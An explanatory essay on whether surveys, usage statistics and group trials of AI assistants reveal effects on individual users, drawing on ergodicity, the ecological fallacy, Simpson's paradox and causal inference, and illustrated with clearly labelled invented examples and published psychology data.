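# Whether population-level evaluations show how AI systems affect individual users

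## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Population-level evaluations of AI pool data from many people to measure how AI systems affect their users. They provide most of the evidence about AI assistants, which are conversational systems such as ChatGPT that people use for work, advice or company. In a survey, researchers ask a sample of people about themselves and their use of assistants, and look for patterns in the answers. A usage statistic summarises activity on a platform, such as the share of conversations about writing. In a group trial, researchers randomly assign people to conditions, such as using an assistant or going without one, and compare the group averages.

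Each of these methods produces numbers that describe a population. A user, or a teacher or doctor advising that user, often wants to know how an assistant affects one person over time. Since the 1940s, psychologists and statisticians have studied how findings about populations relate to individuals, mostly without AI in mind.

### One survey and one user

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people once about their use of AI tools and scored their critical thinking. People who used the tools more had lower scores. The paper gives two values for this correlation, −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is no relation. By contrast, in a survey of Chinese undergraduates, *The association between generative AI use and university students’ critical thinking* found that heavier users rated their own analytical skills higher.

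Suppose an accountant who has begun to use an assistant every day reads about Gerlich's result and asks whether using it more will make her reason worse. Her question runs together three that need different evidence:

- Do heavy users of assistants reason less well than light users?
- Does using an assistant lower people's reasoning on average?
- Will using an assistant more lower her own reasoning?

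Gerlich's survey is direct evidence of how heavy and light users differ. It is much weaker evidence about average effects, because people who find reasoning hard may turn to AI more often, and because other traits may affect both use and scores. Younger participants used AI tools more and scored lower, while more educated participants used them less and scored higher. Heavy users could therefore reason less well than light users even if assistants harmed nobody. The survey provides almost no evidence about the accountant herself, since an assistant could harm her even if its average effect were zero.

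Writers can easily describe differences among people as if they were changes in a person. Gerlich calls the negative correlation a "decline" in critical thinking skills, but the survey was taken only once, so it can't show whether anyone's skills declined.

### The data box

The psychologist Raymond Cattell pictured all possible measurements as a box whose dimensions are persons, variables and occasions. Each cell holds one person's value on one variable at one time. Real studies fill only part of the box, and Hamaker (2024), in *Intra-individual versus inter-individual variation*, sorts common designs by the part they fill. A cross-sectional study measures many people on one occasion. A panel study measures many people on a few occasions. A single-person study measures one person on many occasions, which gives a time series.

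Gerlich surveyed 666 people once each. Answering the accountant's question requires measuring her many times. Even if she had taken part in the survey, her answers from that one day would not show how she had changed over time.

Filling the whole box is possible but laborious. For the COGITO study, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin measured 100 variables on 100 days in 100 people from each of two age groups. In *A Conversation between Theory, Methods, and Data*, Boker and Martin (2018) marked the study's tenth anniversary by using the example of typing to explain why different slices of the box can give different answers.

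### Fast typists and typing fast

Boker and Martin simulated three studies of typing speed and accuracy. In one, a scientist tests 100 typists once each to show a policy maker how speed and accuracy are related in the population. Faster typists turn out to be more accurate. A clinician then wonders whether a client who concentrates on speed will also become more accurate. The scientist tests four typists ten times each within a day and finds the opposite relation, with each typist making more mistakes when typing faster.

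The reversal comes from differences in typing ability. Ability varies a great deal from person to person, and good typists are both quick and accurate, as *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* points out. When many people are each tested once, these differences outweigh the trade-off between speed and care. One typist's ability hardly changes within a day, so the trade-off shows up in that person's results.

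Researchers call a relation between-person when it concerns stable differences between people, such as the difference between habitually fast and habitually slow typists. A within-person relation concerns one person's departures from his or her own usual level. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation*, show how the two combine in any single measurement:

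*score − group mean = (score − person's own mean) + (person's own mean − group mean)*

Suppose the accountant normally spends three hours a day with her assistant, the average user spends one, and a survey reaches her on a day when she spent two. Those two hours count as high use in a correlation across people, because they are one hour above the group average, but as low use in a correlation across her days, because they are one hour below her usual three.

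A cross-sectional correlation therefore mixes both kinds of difference, in proportions that depend on who is in the sample. If the scientist had tested 100 typists of identical ability, the single test would have shown the trade-off, because only momentary variation would have been left. In general, results across people can stand in for results within a person only under strict conditions, known as ergodicity.

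In Boker and Martin's remaining study, an educator asks whether training can make people both faster and more accurate, and the scientist trains typists over 100 sessions. Speed and accuracy both rise over the course of training, but within any ten consecutive sessions, typists are still less accurate when they type faster. The relation between speed and accuracy within one person is therefore negative over a day and positive over months. Anyone asking what happens within a person, including how an assistant affects a user, has to specify the timescale.

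### The ecological fallacy and Simpson's paradox

Drawing conclusions about individuals from results about groups is known as the ecological fallacy, a name that comes from work on geographic areas. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) compared two correlations between foreign birth and illiteracy in the 1930 United States census. Across individuals the correlation was 0.118, so immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate. Across states it was −0.526, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. (Researchers who corrected the state data in 2011 got −0.46, which is still clearly negative.) Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population had high literacy, and the state correlation reflected that pattern.

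Robinson's "individual" correlation still compares different people at one time. In the accountant's case, the same error can occur one level down, when a pattern across people is taken to describe one person's series of days. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025) point out in *Ecological fallacy* that if 20% of adults smoke, it does not follow that each adult smokes 20% of the time. They also explain that the error can go unnoticed because researchers habitually report a result in the plural, about adolescents and mothers, and then explain it in the singular, as something that happens between an adolescent and his mother.

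In Simpson's paradox, the most extreme form of the mismatch, a relation that holds in a whole population is reversed in every subgroup. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with simplified figures based on graduate admissions at Berkeley, in which 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to two faculties.

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
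|---|---|---|
| Faculty A | 820 of 900 (91%) | 680 of 700 (97%) |
| Faculty B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |
| Both together | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |

Each faculty admits women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admits men at a higher rate, because three times as many women as men apply to the faculty that rejects most applicants. The typing example has the same structure, with persons in place of faculties and days in place of applicants. Kievit and colleagues also note that children with higher IQs drink more alcohol as adults, on average, but few readers would conclude that drinking raises IQ. The same mistake is harder to catch with assistants and reasoning, because the wrong inference sounds plausible.

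Full reversals may be fairly rare. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which they occurred in 1.67% of randomly generated tables, though the rate in data on human behaviour could be quite different. Smaller mismatches also matter to an individual. A relation may be strong across people but weak within most of them. According to *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science*, a between-person finding may describe a subgroup well, or fail to describe anyone.

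### The effect on one person and the average effect

The comparison so far has concerned correlations, but the accountant wants to know whether using the assistant changes her reasoning. Even a within-person correlation, drawn from a diary of her own days, could mislead her. If she uses the assistant more when she is tired, her reasoning will look worse on days of heavy use even if the assistant has no effect on it.

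Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the definition of a causal effect that most statisticians now use, building on earlier work by Donald Rubin. Take one person, *u*, and two conditions, such as a year with an assistant (*t*) and the same year without one (*c*). Two outcomes are then possible for that person: *Y<sub>t</sub>(u)*, her score on a reasoning test after the year with the assistant, and *Y<sub>c</sub>(u)*, her score after the year without. The individual treatment effect is the difference between them:

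*Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u)*

She can live through the year only once, so one of the two scores will never exist and nobody can observe the difference between them. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Better tests and larger samples do not remove it, because the missing score would have to come from a year that did not happen.

A group trial gets around the problem by changing the target. The average treatment effect is the mean of the individual effects across a population, and the mean of the differences equals the difference between the means:

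*average of (Y<sub>t</sub> − Y<sub>c</sub>) = average of Y<sub>t</sub> − average of Y<sub>c</sub>*

The two averages on the right can come from different people. Researchers randomly assign who gets the assistant, so that the two groups differ at the start only by chance, and then subtract one group's average score from the other's. This lets them estimate the average of the individual effects without observing any of them.

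How useful the average effect is depends on who is asking. In Holland's example, it is the right number for a state education director choosing one reading programme for every first grader. It is a good guide for a single person only if effects are similar from person to person. Suppose an assistant raises half of its users' test scores by ten points and lowers the other half's by ten. A perfectly run trial would find an average effect of zero, which is wrong by ten points for every participant. Holland wrote that if effects vary widely and one particular person is of interest, the average may be irrelevant to that person, however carefully researchers estimate it.

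Holland also described a way to learn about a single case if two assumptions hold. The response to each condition must not depend on when it occurs, and exposure to one condition must not change the later response to the other. A light switch meets both requirements, so flicking it on and off a few times is enough to learn what it does to that lamp. N-of-1 trials, in which one person alternates between conditions, apply this reasoning to people. This approach works far better for some outcomes than for others. For example, a child who has spent a year on a new arithmetic course cannot then take the standard one as if she had learned nothing.

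### What counts as an effect, and for how long

An assistant may affect how well a user reasons through a problem, what she believes, which skills she keeps when she works alone, her mood, or how much she comes to depend on it. These outcomes do not change together or at the same speed. A bad mood after an unhelpful conversation may lift within hours, but a skill that she stops practising for years may come back slowly or only in part. In Boker and Martin's model of ability, repeated use or neglect of a skill gradually changes the underlying capacity, while a momentary choice to hurry changes only performance at that moment.

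Studies of assistants measure effects over correspondingly different periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) used randomised trials with 1,222 people to measure how well they worked, and how soon they gave up, once they no longer had AI help. They performed better with the help and worse after losing it. The accountant would therefore have to say whether she means her reasoning with the assistant or without it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot over five days and rated, among other things, how close they felt to it and whether they would act on its advice. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) measured the well-being of users of Character.AI, a platform for conversations with artificial characters, twice, about a year apart. There may be no natural interval for measuring dependence. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three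 Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drew on 334 Reddit entries in which users described their own addictive use.

Few studies check whether an effect outlasts its cause. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for 14 days with users who gave them up for one day. Two weeks after the longer break ended, the 14-day group still reported less loneliness than the one-day group. They also reported still using AI less, although the usage data that some participants shared showed no clear difference between the groups. The lower loneliness may be a lasting effect of the break, or it may have persisted because people had not yet fully resumed their use of AI.

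## The ergodicity argument and its critics

The conditions under which a result about many people also describes one person come from physics. In the nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann and other physicists explained the temperature and pressure of gases by the motion of their molecules. In a simplified picture, a physicist can find a molecule's average speed by averaging the speeds of all the molecules at one instant (an ensemble average) or by averaging one molecule's speed over a very long time (a time average). A system is ergodic if the two averages agree. In the 1930s, George Birkhoff and John von Neumann proved the ergodic theorems, which set out when the two averages agree.

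Gas molecules are good candidates for ergodicity because they are largely interchangeable. Denny Borsboom and Jonas Haslbeck point out in *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* that the molecules differ only in position and momentum. People differ in many more ways, and they change as they learn and grow older.

Psychologists had long suspected that averages could mislead about individuals. According to *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, Peter Molenaar seems to have been the first to connect this problem with ergodicity. He made the case in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), where "idiographic" refers to the study of single individuals. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) quotes Molenaar as writing that "what is lacking is the scientific study of the individual".

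Molenaar criticised the usual method of psychological research. His paper *On the relation between person-oriented and subject-specific approaches* describes how researchers draw a random sample from a population they presume to be homogeneous, analyse how its members differ and generalise the results to the population. Regression, analysis of variance and factor analysis all normally work this way. Molenaar still wanted general laws, and his *On the necessity to use person-specific data analysis approaches in psychology* presents a method for finding a model that many people share, starting from a separate time series for each person.

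### Homogeneity and stationarity

Let *X<sub>i</sub>(t)* be the score of person *i* at time *t*, for example how well the accountant reasons on a given day. Her scores are stationary if their mean, their variance and their relation to earlier and later scores stay the same over time:

- *E[X<sub>i</sub>(t)] = μ<sub>i</sub>* at every time *t*
- *Var[X<sub>i</sub>(t)] = σ<sub>i</sub>²* at every time *t*
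- *Cov[X<sub>i</sub>(t), X<sub>i</sub>(t + k)] = γ<sub>i</sub>(k)*, which depends on the gap *k* between two measurements but not on when they take place

Stationarity allows day-to-day variation but rules out lasting changes, such as a slow decline or growing variability. With two variables, such as assistant use and reasoning, the relation between them must also stay constant.

Homogeneity requires everyone in the population to have the same mean, variance and covariances, so that *μ<sub>i</sub> = μ*, *σ<sub>i</sub>² = σ²* and *γ<sub>i</sub>(k) = γ(k)* for every person *i*.

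*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* illustrates the result with a spreadsheet of 100 participants in rows and 100 occasions in columns, where each cell might hold a participant's minutes of physical activity that day. If the process is ergodic, the mean and standard deviation of one column (100 people on one day) match those of one row (one person over 100 days). The match would be approximate at this size and would improve as the spreadsheet grew.

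Molenaar's argument then runs as follows:

1. A survey taken once collects one score from each of many people. Each score is a draw from that person's own distribution of possible scores.
2. If everyone has the same distribution and it never changes, a thousand draws from a thousand people look like a thousand draws from one person over a long time. The survey then describes each individual as well as the population.
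3. If people have different distributions, or if the distributions change, the survey mixes draws from many distributions. The mixture need not resemble any one of them.
4. People differ in lasting ways, and they learn, develop and decline. Most psychological processes therefore fail at least one condition.
5. Researchers who want to know what happens within a person have to measure people over time.

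In *Advances in Dynamic Factor Analysis of Psychological Processes*, Molenaar and Ram (2009) present the gap between the population and individual levels as a direct consequence of the ergodic theorems. But the theorems support only the mathematical part of this claim. Whether people differ and change enough to matter is an empirical question, and the answer could vary between processes.

Homogeneity is a stricter condition than it may seem, because people can react in exactly the same way and still not meet it. In an invented example from Hamaker and Schuurman, a researcher asks several people to record each evening how much they drank and how anxious they feel. They all become less anxious after a drink, by the same amount. The researcher then surveys a large sample on a single evening and finds that those who drank more are more anxious. The participants all react to alcohol in the same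 way, but their usual levels of drinking and anxiety differ, much as the typists' abilities did.

### Why assistant users are unlikely to meet the conditions

Learning to use an assistant breaks stationarity. In her first weeks, the accountant may ask vague questions and accept weak answers, so her work suffers on the days she relies on the assistant most. Six months later, she may know which tasks it handles well and do her best work on the days she relies on it most. A single correlation between reliance and work quality over the whole period would describe neither phase. A survey of many users would also mix people in their first week with people in their third year.

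If a user loses a skill through lack of practice, the mean of her unaided scores falls over time. Growing trust can harm her without changing any average. Suppose she uses the assistant for three hours a day all year but checks fewer and fewer of its answers. Her hours of use stay constant, but the relation between those hours and her mistakes changes. Developers also keep replacing the models behind their assistants, so even a user who never changed would face a changing product.

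Hamaker and Schuurman give a similar example of a student learning calculus, who is often frustrated at first and less so later. They add that few processes are stationary over a lifetime, but some are nearly stationary for shorter periods, and that finer measurement can reveal changes that coarser measurement missed. A new user's first year is almost certainly not stationary, though an experienced user's two-week diary may come close.

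Differences between users violate homogeneity, and the accountant's usual three hours a day, against an average of one, is already enough to do so. Users may also differ in how they react. In an example Hamaker and Schuurman base on a 1993 study by Bernhard Schmitz and Ellen Skinner, schoolchildren tended to feel more in control after doing well, but some then put in more effort while others relaxed. Similarly, after a good answer from an assistant, one person might go on to a harder question and another might stop thinking about the problem.

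### What a cross-sectional correlation contains

When a process is not ergodic, a survey still measures something, and Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, worked out what. Her starting point is that the covariance of two variables across people has two parts. One is the average covariance within persons, and the other is the covariance between people's long-run means. Dividing by the total standard deviations turns this sum into a formula for the correlation ρ that a survey would find:

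*ρ = √(ICC<sub>X</sub> · ICC<sub>Y</sub>) · ρ<sub>B</sub> + √((1 − ICC<sub>X</sub>)(1 − ICC<sub>Y</sub>)) · ρ<sub>W</sub>*

The terms have these meanings:

- ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of a measure's total variance that comes from stable differences between people. At 1, nobody ever departs from his or her usual level. At 0, everyone has the same usual level.
- ρ<sub>B</sub> is the between-person correlation, calculated from people's long-run means.
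- ρ<sub>W</sub> is the within-person correlation, pooled over everyone.

An invented example shows how far these numbers can drift apart. Let *X* be daily use of an assistant and *Y* the quality of a person's reasoning that day. Both intraclass correlations are 0.6, so the weights in the formula are 0.6 and 0.4. People who habitually use the assistant more reason less well on the whole, with ρ<sub>B</sub> = −0.5. On days when people use it more than usual, they tend to reason better than usual, with ρ<sub>W</sub> = +0.3. The survey would then find

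*ρ = 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.30 + 0.12 = −0.18*

Suppose the pooled correlation of +0.3 combines two groups of users, equal in size and variance. The day-to-day correlation between use and reasoning is +0.8 in one group and −0.2 in the other.

| Question about the invented population | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Do people who used the assistant more on the day of the survey reason worse that day? | −0.18 |
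| Do habitually heavy users reason worse than habitually light users? | −0.5 |
| Pooling all users, do people reason better on days when they use it more than usual? | +0.3 |
| Does this hold within each person in the first half? | +0.8 |
| Does this hold within each person in the second half? | −0.2 |

A reader who saw only the survey would conclude that assistant use goes with slightly worse reasoning. If the accountant belongs to the first half, this conclusion has the wrong sign for her and greatly understates the strength of the relation. It is nearly right for someone in the second half, but only by coincidence. The pooled correlation of +0.3 has the right sign for the accountant, but no user in this population has a correlation close to it. All five numbers are correlations, so we can't tell from them what the assistant causes.

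The two parts of the formula can also cancel each other out. Hamaker and Hoekstra imagine a researcher who finds no relation between coffee and nervousness across people, while a colleague finds a positive relation within every person she studies. Both can be right under the formula if people who habitually drink more coffee are calmer on average.

Asking people about several days instead of one would help, but less than one might expect. *Observed Correlations between Person-means Depend on Within-person Correlations* (2024) explains why. A person's average over a few days still reflects some daily ups and downs, so within-person correlations affect what looks like a between-person result. In the invented population, averaging ten unrelated days per person would give a correlation of −0.45, still weaker than the true −0.5.

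### Two curiosities in the formula

Hamaker points out that the within-person correlation ρ<sub>W</sub> need not equal the average of individual people's correlations. Researchers calculate ρ<sub>W</sub> by averaging everyone's covariances and variances before dividing, so people who fluctuate more have more influence on the result.

In one of Hamaker's examples, the covariance is 1 for everybody, but the variance of both variables is 1.25 in half the population and 5 in the other half. The person-specific correlations are therefore 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 1/5 = 0.2, which average 0.5. The average variance is 3.125, so ρ<sub>W</sub> is 1/3.125 = 0.32.

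The average of +0.8 and −0.2 matched ρ<sub>W</sub> because the invented assistant users had equal variances. Suppose instead that users in the first half keep steady habits, with a variance of 1 on both measures, while the others vary more, with a variance of 4. Each person's correlation stays the same, but the covariances become +0.8 and −0.8, which cancel, so ρ<sub>W</sub> falls to zero. A researcher who had diaries from all these users but published only the pooled result would report that use and reasoning are unrelated within persons, even though they are related in every user.

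Even when everyone has the same usual level, a survey may not describe the average person, let alone each individual. In one of Hamaker's cases, both intraclass correlations are zero, yet the cross-sectional correlation is 0.32 and the average person-specific correlation is 0.5.

The weights sum to one only if the two intraclass correlations are equal. Otherwise they sum to less, and the cross-sectional correlation can be closer to zero than both the between-person and within-person correlations. In another of Hamaker's examples, the between-person and within-person correlations are both 0.45, but the intraclass correlations are 0.2 and 0.8. Each weight is then 0.4, and the cross-sectional correlation is 0.36.

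Assistant use and reasoning could easily have this mismatch. How much someone uses an assistant may depend mostly on the day's work, while how well they reason may depend mostly on lasting ability. A survey would then mostly compare temporary differences in use with lasting differences in reasoning, which have little to do with each other. If the intraclass correlations in the invented example were 0.2 for use and 0.8 for reasoning, the survey would find a correlation of −0.08 instead of −0.18. Many readers would conclude from this that assistants hardly matter, even though the correlations within and between people would be as strong as before.

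### The strong claim

In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell (2009) wrote that analyses of differences between people provide no information about the individual unless the process being studied meets the ergodic conditions, which they said is rare. When a process doesn't meet them, they wanted analyses of variation within each person to replace the standard analyses.

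Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, calls the inference from samples to individuals the "ergodic fallacy". She argues that psychological phenomena are non-ergodic and that variation between individuals is therefore "uninformative" about variation within them. Uher, Arnulf and colleagues (2025), in *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)*, want psychologists to look for general patterns by analysing each person separately and then comparing the results. One method they recommend is pervasiveness analysis, which counts how many individuals show an effect instead of testing for it in the group mean, as is conventional.

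They have good reason to complain about common practice. Speelman, Parker and colleagues found the fallacy in the vast majority of articles they searched from three highly cited journals in clinical, educational and cognitive psychology. Research on why people fail to act on their intentions is a typical case. It mostly compares people with one another, and according to *Beyond the cross‐section*, researchers often infer that the same relations hold within each person.

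Larger samples do not fix the problem. Researchers prefer them because random errors average out, making the population estimate more precise, as *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data* explains. A survey of a million people from the invented population would put the correlation very close to −0.18, but the accountant's own correlation would still be +0.8.

However, "uninformative" is too strong. Ergodicity guarantees that results at the population and individual levels are the same. Without it, the results can differ but still be related. In Hamaker's formula, the survey correlation depends partly on the within-person correlation, so the survey provides some information about it. How much it provides depends on the other terms in the formula.

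The strong claim would also undermine the research that its supporters favour. Hamaker and Schuurman note that without ergodicity, researchers cannot simply generalise from one person to another, or from one period to the next. The accountant is still learning to use her assistant, so her own process is not stationary. Last spring's diary is still a useful, if imperfect, guide to her next spring, which would be impossible if non-ergodic data were uninformative. By the same reasoning, other people's data can also be some guide to her, though usually a worse one.

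### Conditional ergodicity

In 2018 Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus used several sets of repeated measurements to argue that group findings generalise to individuals only if the processes are ergodic. In their 2019 reply, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried accepted that psychological data are rarely ergodic but denied that generalisation requires ergodicity.

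Ergodicity is necessary for every statistic to match across the population and individual levels, but Hamaker's formula shows that a single correlation can match without it. Suppose that AI use and reasoning have a correlation of +0.3 within every user and also between users' long-run means, and that both intraclass correlations are 0.6. A survey would find a correlation of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.3, which is correct for every user, even though the process is not ergodic because users have different means.

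Often it's enough for the correlation across people and the correlation within one person to have the same direction. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives height and weight as an example. Taller people are usually heavier, and a growing child usually gains weight, so both correlations are positive. According to the same article, the directions are likely to differ when two aspects of performance draw on the same resource. People with more of the resource do better on both, but a person who uses more of it on the first has less for the second. Typing speed and accuracy are related in this way, and perhaps so are the time an employee spends practising a skill and the amount of work she gets done.

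Adolf and Fried therefore treat ergodicity as a matter of degree and propose the term conditional ergodicity for a process that may become ergodic once researchers account for how people differ and change. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* specifies that researchers must control for stable and changing factors that affect the within-person and between-person levels differently, and that what remains must be homogeneous and stationary.

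In the invented population, the first half of users might be people who check the assistant's answers, and the second half people who accept them unread. If researchers recorded this habit and subtracted each person's usual level from their scores, they would find a relation of +0.8 for everyone in the first group and −0.2 for everyone in the second. A finding about people who check would then apply to the accountant if she checks.

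It is hard to know what to control for. Checking, experience, the kind of work and tiredness might all matter, as might something nobody has thought to measure. Subtracting each person's usual level also requires repeated measurements, which a one-time survey lacks. If researchers keep adding characteristics, they eventually reach a group of one and are back to studying individuals. Adolf and Fried acknowledge that how many factors are needed, and whether the conclusions are still meaningful, will depend on the phenomenon, the population and the time span.

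Random assignment balances even unmeasured differences between groups. Adolf and Fried therefore hold that, if a treatment effect is stable over time, researchers can interpret it as a change within the average person. But the average person may not resemble any actual one, such as when an assistant helps half its users and harms the rest.

Adolf and Fried also criticise the debate for focusing on differences between people and neglecting change over time. Data collected several times a day over many days, for example, contain within-day and day-to-day effects, and researchers who mix them will misunderstand both. A user might rely on her assistant in the afternoon because she is tired, and separately use it more during busy weeks.

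### What group patterns say about theories

Borsboom and Haslbeck accept that researchers generally cannot calculate an individual's statistics from a group's, but they object that science has other ways to learn from data. Researchers discovered that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing smokers with non-smokers. They did not need a time series of one person's smoking and tumours, which would be of little use for studying an event like the onset of cancer.

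They call the alternative indirect inference. A theory about what happens inside a person usually implies something about how people will differ from one another. If those differences don't appear in the population, the theory is wrong or incomplete. Group data can therefore rule out some theories, although many may remain.

The critics' main example is a computer model of panic disorder. A person notices signs of arousal such as a racing heart, reads them as a threat, and becomes more aroused, which can escalate into a panic attack within minutes. An earlier version of the model implied that everyone who had panic attacks would also develop persistent worry and avoidance. A large epidemiological survey found that some people had occasional attacks and no further symptoms, so the modellers added a person's beliefs about whether they can cope with a threat without fleeing. A comparison between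 people thus corrected a theory about a process within one person.

Borsboom and Haslbeck based their conclusions about the model on a simulation of 500 people with different starting beliefs. They ran the model for four weeks, and about a fifth of the simulated people developed the disorder. They could derive both the correlations within one person and the pattern of symptoms across all 500 from the same simulated data, and researchers can compare both with real data. Borsboom and Haslbeck insist on this kind of formal model because verbal theories are usually too vague to have definite consequences for either individuals or populations.

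The same approach could work for assistants. One theory might be that the more anyone uses an assistant, the more it erodes their reasoning. If heavy and light users started out equal, heavy users should eventually reason worse. If a survey found the opposite, a defender of the theory would have to add an assumption, for instance that people who reason well are more likely to take up assistants. Finding the predicted gap would support the theory only weakly, because other theories predict the same gap, such as that weaker reasoners turn to assistants more often, or that some users lose skill while others gain it.

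Borsboom and Haslbeck themselves describe indirect inference as weaker than direct statistical inference, and they expect time series from individuals to constrain theories of change more strongly than group data do. The evidence in the smoking example is similarly limited. It established that smoking can cause cancer in people, which gives any smoker a reason to stop, but it doesn't show whether a particular smoker will fall ill.

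Group comparisons do have one advantage, which is that they can reflect effects that build up over years. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* argues that differences between people result partly from changes within them over many years. A month-long diary can show whether the accountant reasons better on days of heavy use, but not what ten years of heavy use will do to her. For slow effects such as the loss of a professional skill, comparing people with different histories may be the only evidence available for a long time, even though those people also differ in many other ways.

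Comparisons between people are also useful in their own right. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, used data from over 4,000 people and found that relations between brain activity and behaviour across people were reversed within individuals. They regard the two analyses as answering different scientific questions. An employer who wants to know whether the firm's heavy AI users need extra training is asking about differences between people, and a survey is a sensible way to find out.

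### How much one survey can rule out

Calculation can address part of the dispute. Because the between-person correlation must lie between −1 and +1, rearranging Hamaker's formula gives the range of within-person correlations that are possible for a given survey result. The survey results below are again invented, and in each case both measures have the same intraclass correlation.

| Survey correlation | Intraclass correlation of both measures | Possible within-person correlation |
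|---|---|---|
| −0.18 | 0.6 | −1 to +1 |
| −0.18 | 0.1 | −0.31 to −0.09 |
| −0.80 | 0.6 | −1 to −0.50 |

The first row supports Molenaar and Uher. When people differ a good deal in their usual levels and the survey correlation is weak, the survey alone is compatible with any within-person correlation. The other two rows support their critics. When nearly all the variation is momentary, or the survey correlation is very strong, the survey is enough to infer at least the direction of the within-person correlation.

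Even the narrow ranges apply only to the pooled within-person correlation. A pooled value of −0.2 could mean that every user has a correlation of −0.2, or that half have −0.9 and half have +0.5. A single survey can't distinguish these cases. It also can't provide the intraclass correlations, because estimating how much people fluctuate around their usual levels requires measuring at least some of them repeatedly.

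Molenaar was therefore right that we cannot assume a group result holds within a person. Applying one to the accountant requires a further reason to think she resembles the group in the relevant respect. The critics have shown that such a reason can exist without full ergodicity. It can come from a well-tested theory, from measured characteristics that explain why users differ, or from repeated measurements showing that users differ little.

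## How far group and individual results differ in practice

Few researchers have had enough repeated measurements to find out how far a population result is from the individuals in that population. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, brought together six suitable data sets from the United States and the Netherlands. None concerned AI, and all but the Dutch diary study involved people with mental disorders or a vulnerability to depression:

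- In an anxiety and depression study, 43 patients and 35 healthy people rated their feelings and behaviour four times a day for 30 days.
- In a sleep study, researchers took about 925 heart measurements from each of 69 people, most of whom had post-traumatic stress disorder, panic disorder or both.
- In a personality disorder study, patients rated their emotions once a day for 100 days. Fisher and colleagues used the 83 who answered most often.
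- In a drug trial for depression, 63 patients rated their emotions up to ten times a day for six days before treatment.
- In a mindfulness trial, 64 participants followed the same schedule.
- In a Dutch diary study, 535 members of the public rated their emotions up to three times a day for 30 days.

Fisher and colleagues used the same observations to calculate correlations within each person and across people. The data from the anxiety and depression study can be laid out as a table with a column for each of the 78 participants and a row for each occasion. Each column is one person's time series, which gives that person's own correlation between, say, depressed mood and worry. Each row contains one set of answers from each participant, like a survey taken once, and gives a correlation across people. They drew 78 rows at random so they could compare 78 individual correlations with 78 cross-sectional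 ones. Because the same people supplied both, a difference between the two sets cannot come from recruiting different kinds of people.

### Average correlations

Fisher and colleagues made nine such comparisons. Spread in the table below means the standard deviation of the correlations.

| Pair of measures | Average across people | Average within a person | Spread across cross-sections | Spread across individuals |
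|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.39 | −0.35 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Positive and negative emotions, personality disorder study | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Positive and negative emotions, drug trial | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
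| Positive and negative emotions, mindfulness trial | −0.50 | −0.58 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Low-arousal emotions (positive and negative), Dutch diaries | −0.66 | −0.46 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| High-arousal emotions (positive and negative), Dutch diaries | −0.43 | −0.39 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The two averages never have opposite signs. Fisher and colleagues judged that the averages agreed in four cases, all involving positive and negative emotions, and disagreed in five. The heart measures are borderline. Their averages are close in the table, but the within-person figure shrank to −0.18 once the researchers removed the tendency of successive measurements to resemble each other. They adjusted only the individual time series, so the adjusted figure is not fully comparable with the group figure. The adjustment made little difference to the emotional measures.

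Group and individual results differ most for symptoms. Depressed people in the sample were usually worriers too, but when one person worried more than usual, their mood was on average only moderately worse. The choice of participants probably widened this gap. Patients would tend to score high on both symptoms and healthy people low on both, which strengthens the correlation across people without affecting the correlation within any one person. In a sample of patients alone, the correlation across people might have been well below 0.71.

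Individuals' correlations between depressed mood and worry also varied widely, from −0.11 to 0.89. Fear and avoidance were positively correlated in every cross-section, but *Person, Population, Mechanism* points out that some individuals showed no such relation and a few showed the reverse, apparently approaching situations more when they were afraid. This could matter for treatment, because therapists treat phobias by having patients face what they avoid, expecting the fear to fade. Fisher and colleagues want researchers to test whether patients without the usual link respond to this treatment. A month of ratings can't answer that question, because ordinary changes in a patient's fear and avoidance may not show how she would react if a therapist deliberately changed her behaviour.

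Fisher and colleagues compared the average level of each variable as well as the correlations. For 14 of 15 variables, the individual and cross-sectional averages were statistically indistinguishable and within 7% of each other. This is much weaker evidence for generalising than it sounds, because the two sets of averages came from largely the same numbers and were bound to be close. In a complete table of numbers, the average of the column averages always equals the average of the row averages, however much the columns differ. The one exception, a 45% gap for positive emotions in the drug trial, must reflect missing answers or differences in which answers entered each calculation.

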